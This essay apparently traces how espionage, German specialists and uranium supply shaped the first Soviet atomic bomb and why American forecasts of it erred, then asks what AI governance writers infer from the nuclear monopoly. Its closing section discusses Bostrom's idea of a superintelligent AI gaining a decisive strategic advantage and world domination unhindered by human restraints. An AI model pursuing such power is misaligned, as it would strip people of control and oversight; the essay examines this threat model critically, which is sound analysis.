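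The Smyth Report, the US government's public account of its bomb project, described the methods of making fissile material but left out how implosion worked. A Soviet edition of 30,000 copies went on sale in 1946 for five roubles each. Soviet agents had already supplied much of the same information, so the report is unlikely to have saved the leaders of the Soviet project much time. Its main value may have been that people could read it openly. Kurchatov could not tell his staff where the secret intelligence came from, so he kept much of it to himself, and many of them believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. He could freely give the Smyth Report to an engineer designing a pump or a furnace.

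### What the spies supplied

Espionage first helped Kurchatov choose a direction. In 1943, after learning that the Americans had a working reactor, he decided to concentrate on plutonium, which Chernyshev believes was extremely risky at the time. By September 1944 he was working through 3,000 pages of new material. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he told an official that espionage had let his scientists bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem.

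The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos from 1944 as part of the British delegation. He confessed in January 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Fuchs warned the Soviets that plutonium emits neutrons spontaneously, the problem that had forced Los Alamos to give up its plutonium gun. Kurchatov's group could not have discovered this because it had no plutonium to measure. Fuchs also gave the Soviets a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Khariton's 1946 specification was for a bomb built much like the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*.

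The Soviet Union still had to turn a description on paper into a bomb made from its own parts. Khariton's laboratory had only 36 research staff and 86 engineers in 1947. Its experimenters set off more than 100 tons of explosives while developing the device and had to build new instruments to measure the results. They also had to allow for mistakes or deliberate deception in the stolen information.

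### German specialists

The Soviets took German specialists to the Soviet Union to work on the project and related subjects, about 200 by Holloway's figure or 250 by Chernyshev's. Of these, Nikolaus Riehl mattered most to the first bomb. His company had made uranium metal for the German wartime project. Reactor fuel has to be very pure, because many impurities absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Riehl helped set up uranium metal production at Elektrostal, near Moscow, and after Joe-1 he was the only German made a Hero of Socialist Labour.

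German industry helped too. A chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, made the purified calcium used to produce uranium metal. Steury reports that in January 1947 the works was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year.

A better-known German group, which included the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, worked on separating uranium isotopes at Sukhumi on the Black Sea. Their work came too late for Joe-1, since the first Soviet enrichment plant delivered its first product in November 1949. The first Soviet bomb to use enriched uranium exploded in 1951. American analysts knew where many of these Germans were, but assumed that the shortage of uranium ore cancelled out their help.

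### Uranium and the people who dug it

The Soviet project was short of uranium. In spring 1944 Kurchatov reported that his laboratory had finished its theoretical work and could not go further without it. Soviet mines produced two tons of uranium in concentrates in 1944 and seven in 1945. The F-1 reactor needed about 46 tons and the production reactor 150. At the 1945 rate, the mines would have taken more than six years to fuel F-1 and another 21 to fuel the production reactor. Chernyshev therefore argues that an earlier order from Stalin would hardly have brought the bomb forward.

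The first relief came from Germany, where Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went looking for the remains of the German project in May 1945. They found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton told Holloway that Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building F-1. Chernyshev reports what seems to be the same remark, but gives the saving as "several years". That is hard to believe, because in 1946 the Soviets discovered large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the southern edge of their German zone, and mines there would have supplied F-1 sooner than that.

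About 73 per cent of the uranium the Soviet Union had accumulated by 1949 came from Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the rest came from its own territory. Geologists knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia, and a former director of the Czech mines went prospecting near Tashkent. The search parties recruited mountain climbers. Much of the ore was poor, often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, compared with 50 per cent or more in the best ore available to the Americans. Miners have to dig at least 100 tons of 1 per cent ore to get one ton of uranium.

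Half the project's workforce prospected for uranium or mined it. Holloway counts 200,000 people mining in eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospecting and mining at home. Another 200,000 or more worked in construction. Many of the builders were prisoners from the interior ministry's camps, which Beria could draw on for labor. About 45,000 people built the Urals complex with very little machinery, in roughly the time the Americans had taken to build theirs. The managers also saved time by accepting injuries to workers. Hundreds of workers at the plutonium plants received very high doses of radiation, and half of them were girls and young women.

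Gordin thinks that outsiders underestimated what Stalin could extract from a ruined economy by force. That seems right about labour, but fear did less to speed up the technical work. The project missed its 1947 deadline, and Chernyshev notes that nobody was severely punished for it. The scientists told a story that Beria had a list of who would be shot if the test failed, and gave the same people the highest honours when it worked. Holloway doubts that the list existed, though he thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position. Stalin also offered rewards. A decree of March 1946 promised a million roubles to whoever led the development of a workable method of producing plutonium.

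### Trying to keep uranium from Stalin

The Combined Development Trust, through which Groves bought up foreign ore, was the main American attempt to prolong the lead. From April 1946 the United States and its partners also restricted exports of any equipment that might help in producing uranium. Steury attributes these controls to COCOM, the Western committee on strategic exports, but COCOM did not exist until late 1949, so the early restrictions must have had some other basis.

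Groves had earlier used cruder methods to keep uranium from the Soviets. Towards the end of the war, he had American bombers destroy a plant north of Berlin that made uranium metal. American troops also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area that was due to pass to the Soviets. Removing the oxide may have done more to deny them uranium than all the trust's contracts. It held enough uranium to fuel F-1 and the production reactor about four times over. Belgium might well have refused to sell Stalin its Congo ore even if Groves had bought none of it.

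The dates limit how much delay the uranium shortage can have caused. F-1 was running sixteen months after Stalin's order, so the shortage could have delayed the crash programme by perhaps a year by then, but hardly more. The Soviets then went from their first reactor to their production reactor in 18 months, four months faster than the Americans had, which does not suggest a serious shortage of fuel. A fair guess is that denying the Soviets uranium gained the United States about a year, nearly all of it before the end of 1946.

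After that, the policy could not work. The trust could buy ore only from known deposits in countries willing to sell, and the best Soviet source was in territory the Red Army occupied. Export controls could not stop Bitterfeld's calcium either, because it never crossed a Western border. In 1949 the Soviet Union's total stock of uranium was still only a quarter of the American one, but its supply for that year was 86 per cent of the American figure.

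### How much time espionage saved

Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union about a year. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years, and the Carnegie Corporation reports Holloway's view as "months or even years". Without the spies, the American monopoly might have lasted a quarter to a half longer.

Some of the disagreement is about credit. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway described a bitter dispute in Russia in the 1990s between scientists and intelligence veterans, with national pride and reputations at stake. In *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993), the bomb's chief designer rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists were responsible for it. Kovalchuk and colleagues work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, so they have little reason to exaggerate what he owed to spies, which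 makes their figure of a year more credible. The record of espionage may also be incomplete. Historians took some 70 years to identify Oscar Seborer, an engineer who passed on design information from Los Alamos, according to *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019).

Stolen plans could save months of design work without bringing the test forward, because the designers and the plutonium plants worked in parallel and the test needed both to finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plutonium takes 48 months and the design takes 30 with stolen plans or 45 without them. The plans save 15 months of design work, but the test happens on the same day. The real project looks similar, because the Urals plant finished the plutonium hemispheres for the first bomb only in August 1949, the month of the test.

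Without Fuchs, designing the bomb might have taken the Soviets longer than producing the plutonium. The delay would have depended largely on when they discovered that a plutonium gun would not work. Los Alamos took a year to get from that discovery to a tested implosion bomb, with far more people than Khariton had. If the Soviets had made the discovery in 1947, using small samples from F-1, and then taken two or even three years, the test would have come at most about a year late. If they had made it only when the production plant delivered its first plutonium in February 1949, the same work would have delayed the test until 1951 or 1952. Delay estimates of a few months and of two years can therefore both be reasonable, depending on when the historian assumes the Soviets would have made the discovery.

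After copying the design, the Soviet Union still had to produce the uranium metal, hundreds of tons of pure graphite for the reactors, and the plutonium itself, whereas somebody who steals an AI model's parameters has the finished product. The production reactor also had problems. Holloway recalls that it was shut down for a year, but the stoppage must have been shorter, because the first Soviet test came only 14 months after the reactor started. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. American reactors had produced about 950 kilograms by then.

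## 1945 to 1949: American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

On 24 August 1949 the CIA circulated its latest forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb. The analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, the same dates they had given for more than a year. The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days later. Scientists, generals and journalists had also been guessing when it would come since 1945, and almost all had predicted too late a date.

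### The forecasts and their errors

The table lists the main forecasts, as reported by Gordin and Steury, and how long after 29 August 1949 each predicted date fell. Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe, Frederick Seitz and Arthur Compton were physicists who had worked on the American project. ORE, the Office of Reports and Estimates, produced the official forecasts for the Central Intelligence Group and then for its successor, the CIA. The last forecast came from the CIA's new Office of Scientific Intelligence.

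| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1945 | Groves | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 3 years 1 month to 6 years 1 month |
| 9 October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years | 1 year 1 month to 16 years 1 month |
| 18 October 1945 | Szilard | Perhaps 6 years | 2 years 2 months |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, more likely 20 | 11 years 3 months to 16 years 3 months |
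| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | 5 years | About 2 years |
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | Between 1950 and 1953 | 4 months to 4 years 4 months |
| 15 December 1947 | ORE | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 | 1 year 4 months; 3 years 4 months |
| May 1948 | Compton | At least 4 years, and perhaps not before 1970 | 2 years 8 months; 20 years 4 months |
| 1 July 1948 | ORE | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 months; 3 years 10 months |
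| 23 July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 | 1 year 4 months |
| 24 August 1949 | Office of Scientific Intelligence | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 10 months; 3 years 10 months |

Very few people predicted too early a date for the Soviet bomb. In December 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg thought the Soviets might need only two years, but by the following April his estimate was five. Bush and Conant had given Stimson the oldest and most accurate forecast, three or four years, in 1944.

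The size of ORE's error depends on the starting date. On 1 July 1948, ORE's most probable date for the Soviet bomb was 60 months away and the actual date was 14 months away, so ORE overstated the remaining time by a factor of more than four. Counted from the Trinity test, ORE predicted about 96 months and the Soviets took just under 50, a factor of about two. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, uses the second method when he writes that the Soviets needed half the predicted time. The first method matters more for planning. An official who began a three-year programme in July 1948 would have expected to finish two years before the Soviet bomb but would have finished almost two years after it.

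### How ORE arrived at its dates

ORE's nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers, with some help from secret sources. But Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly during the war, and by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information of any kind was leaving the Soviet Union. The United States had no agents there. Public Soviet statements did not help either. In November 1947 Molotov announced that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". This was true of the design, but he would also have said it to deter an attack.

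The analysts worked from what they could measure, such as industrial capacity, equipment shortages and uranium ore supplies. In October 1946 they warned that any such forecast was "at best educated guesswork", and they listed American experience among the things they had based theirs on. Lowenhaupt, who was one of the analysts, describes the procedure in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. Engineers ran the group and approached the Soviet project as they would a construction job, working out the shortest time it could take and then allowing for likely delays.

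In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts estimated the shortest time in which the Soviets could build a bomb. They thought the Soviets had at best a very small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. The Americans had taken another 31 and a half months to reach the Trinity test. Adding the same period to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit" for a single bomb.

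The analysts' forecast was too late because they misdated the start of the first Soviet reactor. By 1948 they generally thought it had begun running in the middle or later part of 1947, which gave them an earliest date of mid-1950 for the bomb. The reactor, F-1, had started on 25 December 1946. Adding the 31 and a half months that the Americans took to get from first reactor to first bomb gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before Joe-1. The American timetable was therefore almost exact for this stage, although Steury argues that it was a poor guide to the Soviet project because it left out spying, German help and the knowledge that a bomb would work.

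That accounts for about ten months of the 46-month error. The other 36 months are the allowance for delay, which is the gap between the earliest date and the most probable one. Steury thinks the forecasters made this allowance because they believed export controls and a shortage of uranium were holding the Soviets back.

A report of trouble in Moscow probably strengthened the belief. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), sent to Truman that July, Hillenkoetter wrote that the "highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. This was quite likely true, because Kurchatov was about to miss his 1947 deadline. But Hillenkoetter also admitted that the CIA did not know the Soviet schedule, and a project that was behind that schedule could still be years ahead of the CIA's forecast.

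### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence that the Soviets were further along came from the chemical works at Bitterfeld. In December 1946 one of its engineers told the Americans in Berlin that the works had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues already knew that Riehl's team had used calcium to make uranium metal in Germany and was now in Soviet hands. By mid-January 1947 they had confirmed the order, which was for 30 tons of distilled calcium a month.

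The analysts asked Frank Spedding, an expert on uranium metal in Iowa, what distilled calcium was good for. He explained that calcium reacts with uranium fluoride and leaves an excellent metal, but only if the calcium is very pure. Even a trace of boron carried over into the uranium could stop a reactor. The analysts then looked for an innocent explanation. Wartime Germany had used about 5 tons of calcium a month for radio tubes, at 95 per cent purity, and about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. Nobody in German industry had needed it distilled. American companies made three to five tons a year for non-atomic uses. (Steury gives this as the whole of American production, but Lowenhaupt mentions that a manufacturer was also selling calcium to the atomic programme.)

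The evidence improved throughout 1947. A source inside the works produced shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium that left on 26 July for Elektrostal, where Riehl was working. Spedding analysed samples and found them pure enough to meet American atomic standards. By 1948 a British agent was supplying monthly box-by-box shipping figures, and Lowenhaupt thought the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the operation as the Soviets did.

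In theory, a ton of calcium can produce almost three tons of uranium metal. The analysts assumed about two tons after losses, so 30 tons of calcium a month could yield as much as 60 tons of uranium. At that rate, the Soviets could have made the 150 tons of metal for their production reactor in two and a half months.

In their June 1947 report, the analysts recognised that so much calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they set this evidence aside because they judged Soviet uranium reserves too small to support such a project. They estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium still in the ground, and concluded that the programme was going badly. Their estimate of the reserves rested on geological surveys from before the war, when hardly anybody had been looking for uranium, while the calcium figures came from shipping papers, chemical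 tests and people who worked at the plant.

The estimated reserves should not have affected the date of the first bomb even if they had been right. The 514 tons of oxide contained roughly 435 tons of uranium, and F-1 and the production reactor together held about 196. By the analysts' later figures, each ton of uranium in a reactor would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. A bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki used about six kilograms, which meant processing 15 to 30 tons of uranium. A shortage of ore limits how many bombs a country can build, but even on the American estimate, the Soviets already had enough uranium for several.

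Hillenkoetter came close to recognising this in his memorandum of July 1948. Geologists had by then raised their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves, and the CIA responded by increasing the number of bombs it expected, not by changing the date of the first. It now allowed for up to 20 bombs in 1955 if the first arrived in 1953, or up to 50 if it arrived in 1950. Since the higher estimate of reserves did not bring the forecast date forward, it is hard to see why a shortage of uranium had been a reason for a later date.

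The two estimates of Soviet uranium still disagreed in mid-1949. The Soviets had received enough distilled calcium to make about 1,500 tons of uranium, while the ore estimate allowed for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. The analysts settled on two possibilities, a single large reactor or a reactor of a different type.

Lowenhaupt and his colleagues also had evidence from Bitterfeld that could have corrected their date. The purity limits that the Soviets sent the works in November 1946 had evidently been calculated from theory. In February 1947 the Soviets replaced them with more realistic limits, which they could do because the F-1 reactor had started running in between. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues noticed the change but thought the Soviets had been experimenting with a small mock-up of a reactor. "Our guesses were running six months too late," he wrote. If they had taken the new limits as a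 sign of a working reactor, their own method would have put the first bomb in the second half of 1949.

Lowenhaupt blames hubris, because nobody considered that the uranium estimate might be too low. Steury suggests that the analysts, as scientists, were uncomfortable with the softer information that spies provide. But the Bitterfeld evidence included hard data, such as laboratory analyses and production statistics, and the estimate that the analysts preferred to it was largely a guess about places where no one had looked. Lowenhaupt's explanation seems closer to the truth, though he was writing long afterwards, when he knew the outcome.

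The Americans and British took the calcium seriously enough to plan to sabotage it. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who ran British atomic intelligence, proposed contaminating it with boron to spoil the Soviet reactors. Ordinary boron might have shown up in the chemical tests at Bitterfeld, so the Americans supplied boron enriched in the neutron-absorbing isotope, which would do more damage in a smaller dose. They called the plan Operation Spanner. Then the works stopped distilling calcium for about a year, and Welsh's agent refused to add the larger dose that undistilled calcium would have required. After Joe-1 the Americans returned the boron to storage.

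### Graphite, spies and a moving five years

The analysts counted on a shortage of reactor graphite as well as uranium. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs either very pure graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons. In July 1949 R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained in a covering note to the latest forecast that the Americans had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme, but "not even low grade rumors" of anyone making or buying reactor graphite. If the Soviets were using heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951.

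The Soviets were using graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Kurchatov told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen it because it was quicker. The analysts could also have inferred this from the calcium, because a heavy-water reactor tolerates many more impurities and the Soviets would not have needed such strict purity limits if they were building only that kind. Lowenhaupt explains that the Americans used the same very pure uranium in both types of reactor and assumed the Soviets might do the same.

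Arneson's note also mentions a newly completed Soviet chemical plant that had "the earmarks" of one for extracting plutonium. The analysts allowed for it in their earliest date of mid-1950. But Arneson suggested that the analysts might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to process in it, as the Americans had done during the war. The plant had in fact been open for six months. Here the American precedent did do harm, because it gave Arneson a plausible reason to discount what was probably the most alarming evidence in the file.

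The forecasters left out espionage. Gordin finds that even Groves, who knew more than anyone about Soviet penetration of his project, seems not to have considered it. Steury reports that in July 1950, more than five months after Fuchs confessed, CIA analysts still believed the Soviets had gained nothing from espionage. Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved, so it is difficult to say how many months the omission added to the forecasts. But it would have made them less accurate even if the analysts had been right about uranium and reactors.

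Some of the forecasts are hard to score because it is unclear what event they refer to. In October 1946 ORE expected the Soviets to develop a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 the CIA forecast when they would have "completed" a first bomb, and that September it forecast when they would have exploded one. Burr (2009) notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not begin making them in quantity until 1953. If ORE meant regular production, its first forecast was right. The British forecast of a bomb "by January 1951" could be read as either a most probable date or an earliest date. It was two and a half years more accurate than ORE's if it was a most probable date, but six months less accurate if it was an earliest date.

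Gordin thinks this vagueness helped people to agree. They could mean different things by "five years", and have contradictory reasons for saying it, but the shared number reassured everyone. He sees the same problem in forecasts of artificial general intelligence. Agreement on the official forecasts was similarly reassuring. The State Department, Army, Air Force and Atomic Energy Commission all endorsed the forecast sent to Truman in July 1948, but they had mostly seen the same ore estimates and the same American timetable, so their agreement was very little extra evidence that it was right. Even the British had worked out their figures for Soviet uranium production jointly with the CIA.

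Gordin also argues that "five years" gradually came to mean five years from whenever someone was speaking. Public guesses partly support this. In 1945 and 1946, Szilard, Bethe and Seitz all pointed to 1951. In November 1948 William Laurence, the journalist who had covered the Manhattan Project from the inside, wrote that the country still had about four years, which meant 1952. The expected date had therefore moved only about a year later in three years. ORE, by contrast, did not change its date at all once it had chosen mid-1953, even though evidence about calcium, ore and chemical plants came in for more than a year.

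### Why people with more secrets guessed later

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information generally expected the Soviet bomb later than people with less. Groves, who had the most access, said it would take twenty years. Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and six years later he admitted at his security hearing that this had been a bad guess.

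Gordin gives several reasons. Unlike most outsiders, Groves knew that his trust had bought up nearly all the world's known uranium. He had also seen how much engineering the bomb required, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. The secrets he knew best were therefore about how hard a bomb was to build. Scientists like Bethe had met leading Soviet physicists before the war and thought them quite capable of solving the scientific problems.

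Groves was right about the main obstacles. As he had predicted, obtaining uranium, rebuilding ruined industry and meeting the needs of a hungry population slowed the Soviets most, while the physics gave them relatively little trouble. On Gordin's account, the physicists' forecasts were closer to the actual date partly because they paid less attention to these obstacles, which Stalin then pushed through at enormous cost.

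Groves's three ranges are also easier to understand alongside their conditions. In September he allowed three years for the science and five for the industry if the Soviets made a major effort. If the two overlapped, as they had in America, the total would be five years, which would have been a good forecast. In October he told the House of Representatives that the time would depend on how "all-out" the effort was and how far the Soviets "threw security to the winds". The fifteen to twenty years he gave the Senate in November assumed complete secrecy. He evidently thought a country had to choose between speed and secrecy, but Stalin had both because he could close off whole districts and fill them with prisoners.

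The pattern has exceptions. Bush and Conant knew nearly everything Groves knew and made the best forecast. Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, was hardly an outsider. With so few forecasters, the safest conclusion is that secret information did not make people more accurate, and that it seems to have misled those who knew a great deal about the American effort and almost nothing about the Soviet one. The armed services also had their own reasons for choosing a date. Gordin observes that the Air Force, which would deliver any American bombs, tended to expect the Soviet bomb early, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it late.

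### Alert 112

The Americans learned of Joe-1 because a few officials had refused to rely on the forecasts. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued that continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to learn that another country had tested a bomb. According to *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, an article from Invention & Technology, intelligence officials concluded that nobody could yet detect a distant explosion. General Eisenhower nevertheless gave the Army Air Force the job of detecting foreign tests that September. During the Sandstone tests in the spring of 1948, aircraft carrying filter papers collected bomb debris from the air, which showed that the method worked.

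Money for the detection system was harder to get. Northrup and Rock, in a history of the system written for the CIA's journal, recall that the Air Force first asked for $30 million, which was cut to $12 million and then to $6 million. The Defense Department committee that reviewed the research, chaired by Oppenheimer, supported work on radioactive debris but refused to pay for more research on detecting the sound of an explosion, which it thought unpromising. Oppenheimer did not expect a Soviet bomb for a long time, so the programme is unlikely to have seemed urgent to him. Houghton describes a vicious circle in atomic intelligence generally, in which analysts with little information told officials that there was plenty of time, and the officials then saw no hurry to get better information.

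By the spring of 1949, weather planes were flying regular routes from the North Pole to Guam and Bermuda, carrying filters that their crews changed every three hours. The crews did not know what the filters were for. The aircraft and ground stations had raised 111 alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes.

On 3 September a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter that registered 85 counts a minute. The Air Force had lowered its alert threshold from 100 to 50 a month before, so this filter would not have set off an alert under the old rule. A second filter from the same flight registered 153, enough for an alert under either rule. Technicians kept measuring the radioactivity over the Labor Day weekend, and it began to fade in the way characteristic of fresh fission products. A chart from the previous Friday's intelligence briefing, on the wall of the centre in Washington,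 gave 1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet test.

Over the next two weeks, the Air Force made 92 special flights and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. It also warned the British, whose next routine flight was not due until 14 September, by which time the cloud might have passed. They then flew their own sampling missions north of Scotland. The Navy also found debris in rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington. Chemists can date an explosion from such debris because fission products decay at different rates, so their proportions change from day to day. American and British laboratories agreed that the explosion had taken place in the last days of August.

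Not everyone was ready to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. Hillenkoetter's report to Truman of 9 September, the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), listed four possible sources of the radioactivity: an atomic explosion, a volcano north of Japan, an accident at a Soviet atomic plant, and gas from the American reactors at Hanford that had drifted out over the Pacific and back. He added that one of the Japanese volcanoes had been active on 2 September. Instruments for recording sound and earth tremors had at first shown nothing. The Air Force gave the evidence to a panel led by Vannevar Bush that included Oppenheimer, and on 20 September the panel concluded that the debris came from an atomic bomb. Analysts later found weak signals in the sound recordings from two stations, which helped them fix the time and place of the explosion.

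On 12 September another Defense Department panel, appointed months earlier, recommended scaling back the detection research. By 16 September, while laboratories were still analysing the samples, the department had ordered a stop to spending on the research. The Air Force had to persuade the official in charge to cancel the order.

On the day Bush's panel reported, ORE issued a paper that repeated the forecast of mid-1953. Burr takes this as a sign of how far ORE had lost touch with scientific intelligence. Secrecy may be a more charitable explanation. Hillenkoetter had noted that his report to Truman was receiving "only extremely limited distribution", so ORE's analysts may not have known that their own director had evidence against the forecast.

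### "An error of a few months"

On 17 October Hillenkoetter defended the CIA before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He said he did not think the agency had been taken by surprise, and that its forecast had been wrong by only a few months. He was comparing the test with mid-1950, the earliest date the forecast had considered possible. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, then read out the forecast's most probable date, which was mid-1953. Senator Eugene Milliken called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate".

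Milliken was right. By giving mid-1950 as the earliest possible date, the analysts had claimed that there would be no test before then, so missing that date by ten months does not show that the forecast was nearly correct. In his July 1948 memorandum, Hillenkoetter had told Truman that even mid-1950 was only "remotely possible". The date the CIA called most probable is a fair measure of what it expected, and that date was wrong by 46 months.

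Arneson's note contains a better defence of the forecasts. It explains that because military planners used them and prioritised safety, the analysts assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. A planner who prepared for a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 would have been less than a year late. But there is little sign that anyone did. The Finletter Commission had told Truman not to expect a Soviet bomb before 1953, and the slow pace of civil defence fits that date much better than mid-1950.

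The CIA kept using the flattering comparison. Its *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), issued on 25 October, contrasts the explosion with the earliest date in the July forecast and does not mention 1953. Willard Machle headed the CIA's scientific intelligence office, which had issued the forecast of 24 August. He was franker in private, complaining to Hillenkoetter on 29 September of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" and blaming estimates of Soviet uranium that relied entirely on geological reasoning.

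Steury wonders whether ORE was too busy. Between 1946 and 1949 it wrote about 80 formal estimates, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb, and from 1948 it was preoccupied with Berlin and the Italian elections. But the nuclear analysts produced regular status reports, and Lowenhaupt's account of Bitterfeld describes people trying very hard. More attention would have helped if it had led someone to question the uranium figures.

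### Errors in the other direction

Governments sometimes overestimate how fast their rivals are moving. During the war American scientists believed that Germany was well ahead of them in building a bomb. In 1944 Groves's intelligence teams discovered that it was far behind. The Germans never completed a working reactor, and the Americans who examined their uranium found it full of oxides and holes. Steury's remark that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him cannot be right.

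Both mistakes followed the reputation of the country concerned. American scientists had enormous respect for German physics, and Groves had very little for Soviet engineering. Groves had a single organisation with plenty of authority, and it corrected the first mistake by following the Allied armies into Europe, seizing papers and questioning the scientists. No one could get that kind of access in the Urals.

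American analysts also quickly went from underestimating Soviet capabilities to overestimating them after Joe-1. By early October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States and fly home. Burr comments that this had little to do with the actual situation. In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians similarly feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. In the early 1960s it turned out to have only a few.

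The Americans did get one date right, that of the first Chinese test in 1964, which they announced a few weeks before it happened. This was a much easier forecast than the one ORE had faced, because it covered only weeks and they had satellites that could photograph the test site. Their success suggests that direct observation improves a forecast more than a general decision to be more cautious or more bold. An analyst who always assumed that the rival was ahead would have done better about the Soviet bomb in 1948, but worse about Germany in 1943 and Soviet missiles in 1960.

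## 2014 to 2026: what writers on AI conclude from the monopoly

Writers on advanced AI often draw on the American nuclear monopoly, a kind of precedent that American officials in 1945 did not have. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly take lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Politicians make the comparison too. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the US Energy Secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

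### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how large a lead a country or company would need to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Its holder could set up a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

Bostrom thought the United States might have been in that position before 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells the argument that Washington could have built up its arsenal, threatened Moscow and, if necessary, attacked. Bostrom also described a gentler option, using the bomb as leverage to get a world government that alone held nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence* (2020), a chapter summary on a book blog, reports his explanation that the Americans did not try conquest because the moral, economic, political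 and human toll was too high. People who seize power together also have to fear that a smaller group among them will overthrow the rest. Bostrom warned that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans at nearly everything, might face none of these restraints.

A simpler explanation for American restraint may be that the stockpile was too small. The United States had only thirteen bombs in mid-1947, and even in 1949 the Harmon committee did not expect an atomic offensive to force a Soviet surrender. That falls well short of Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. Truman never had the power to dominate every other country, so the monopoly is poor evidence about how a leader with that power would behave.

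The monopoly is also a poor guide to how a lead in AI might grow. Between 1945 and 1949, the American stock of bombs did nothing to speed up the design of better ones, whereas AI can do AI research. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could expand quickly once one group automates that research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries advance at the same pace, six months apart, and that each speeds up tenfold when it automates AI research. In the six months before the follower does so, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. The follower is still six months behind by the calendar, but the gap in capability is ten times as large.

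### Keeping a large lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States and its allies to build a large lead in superintelligence and keep it. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compares the possible advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade.

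That is roughly the tenfold speed-up in the example above. At that rate a two-year lead is worth 20 years of progress, which fits Aschenbrenner's comparison, but a two-month lead is worth less than two years. For a lead of "mere months" to be decisive, as he also says it could be, progress would have to speed up much more, or a single weapon, such as superhuman hacking, would have to work at once. Somebody also has to build and deploy whatever the AI invents. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do this quickly, but the slow growth of the American stockpile is a reason to doubt it.

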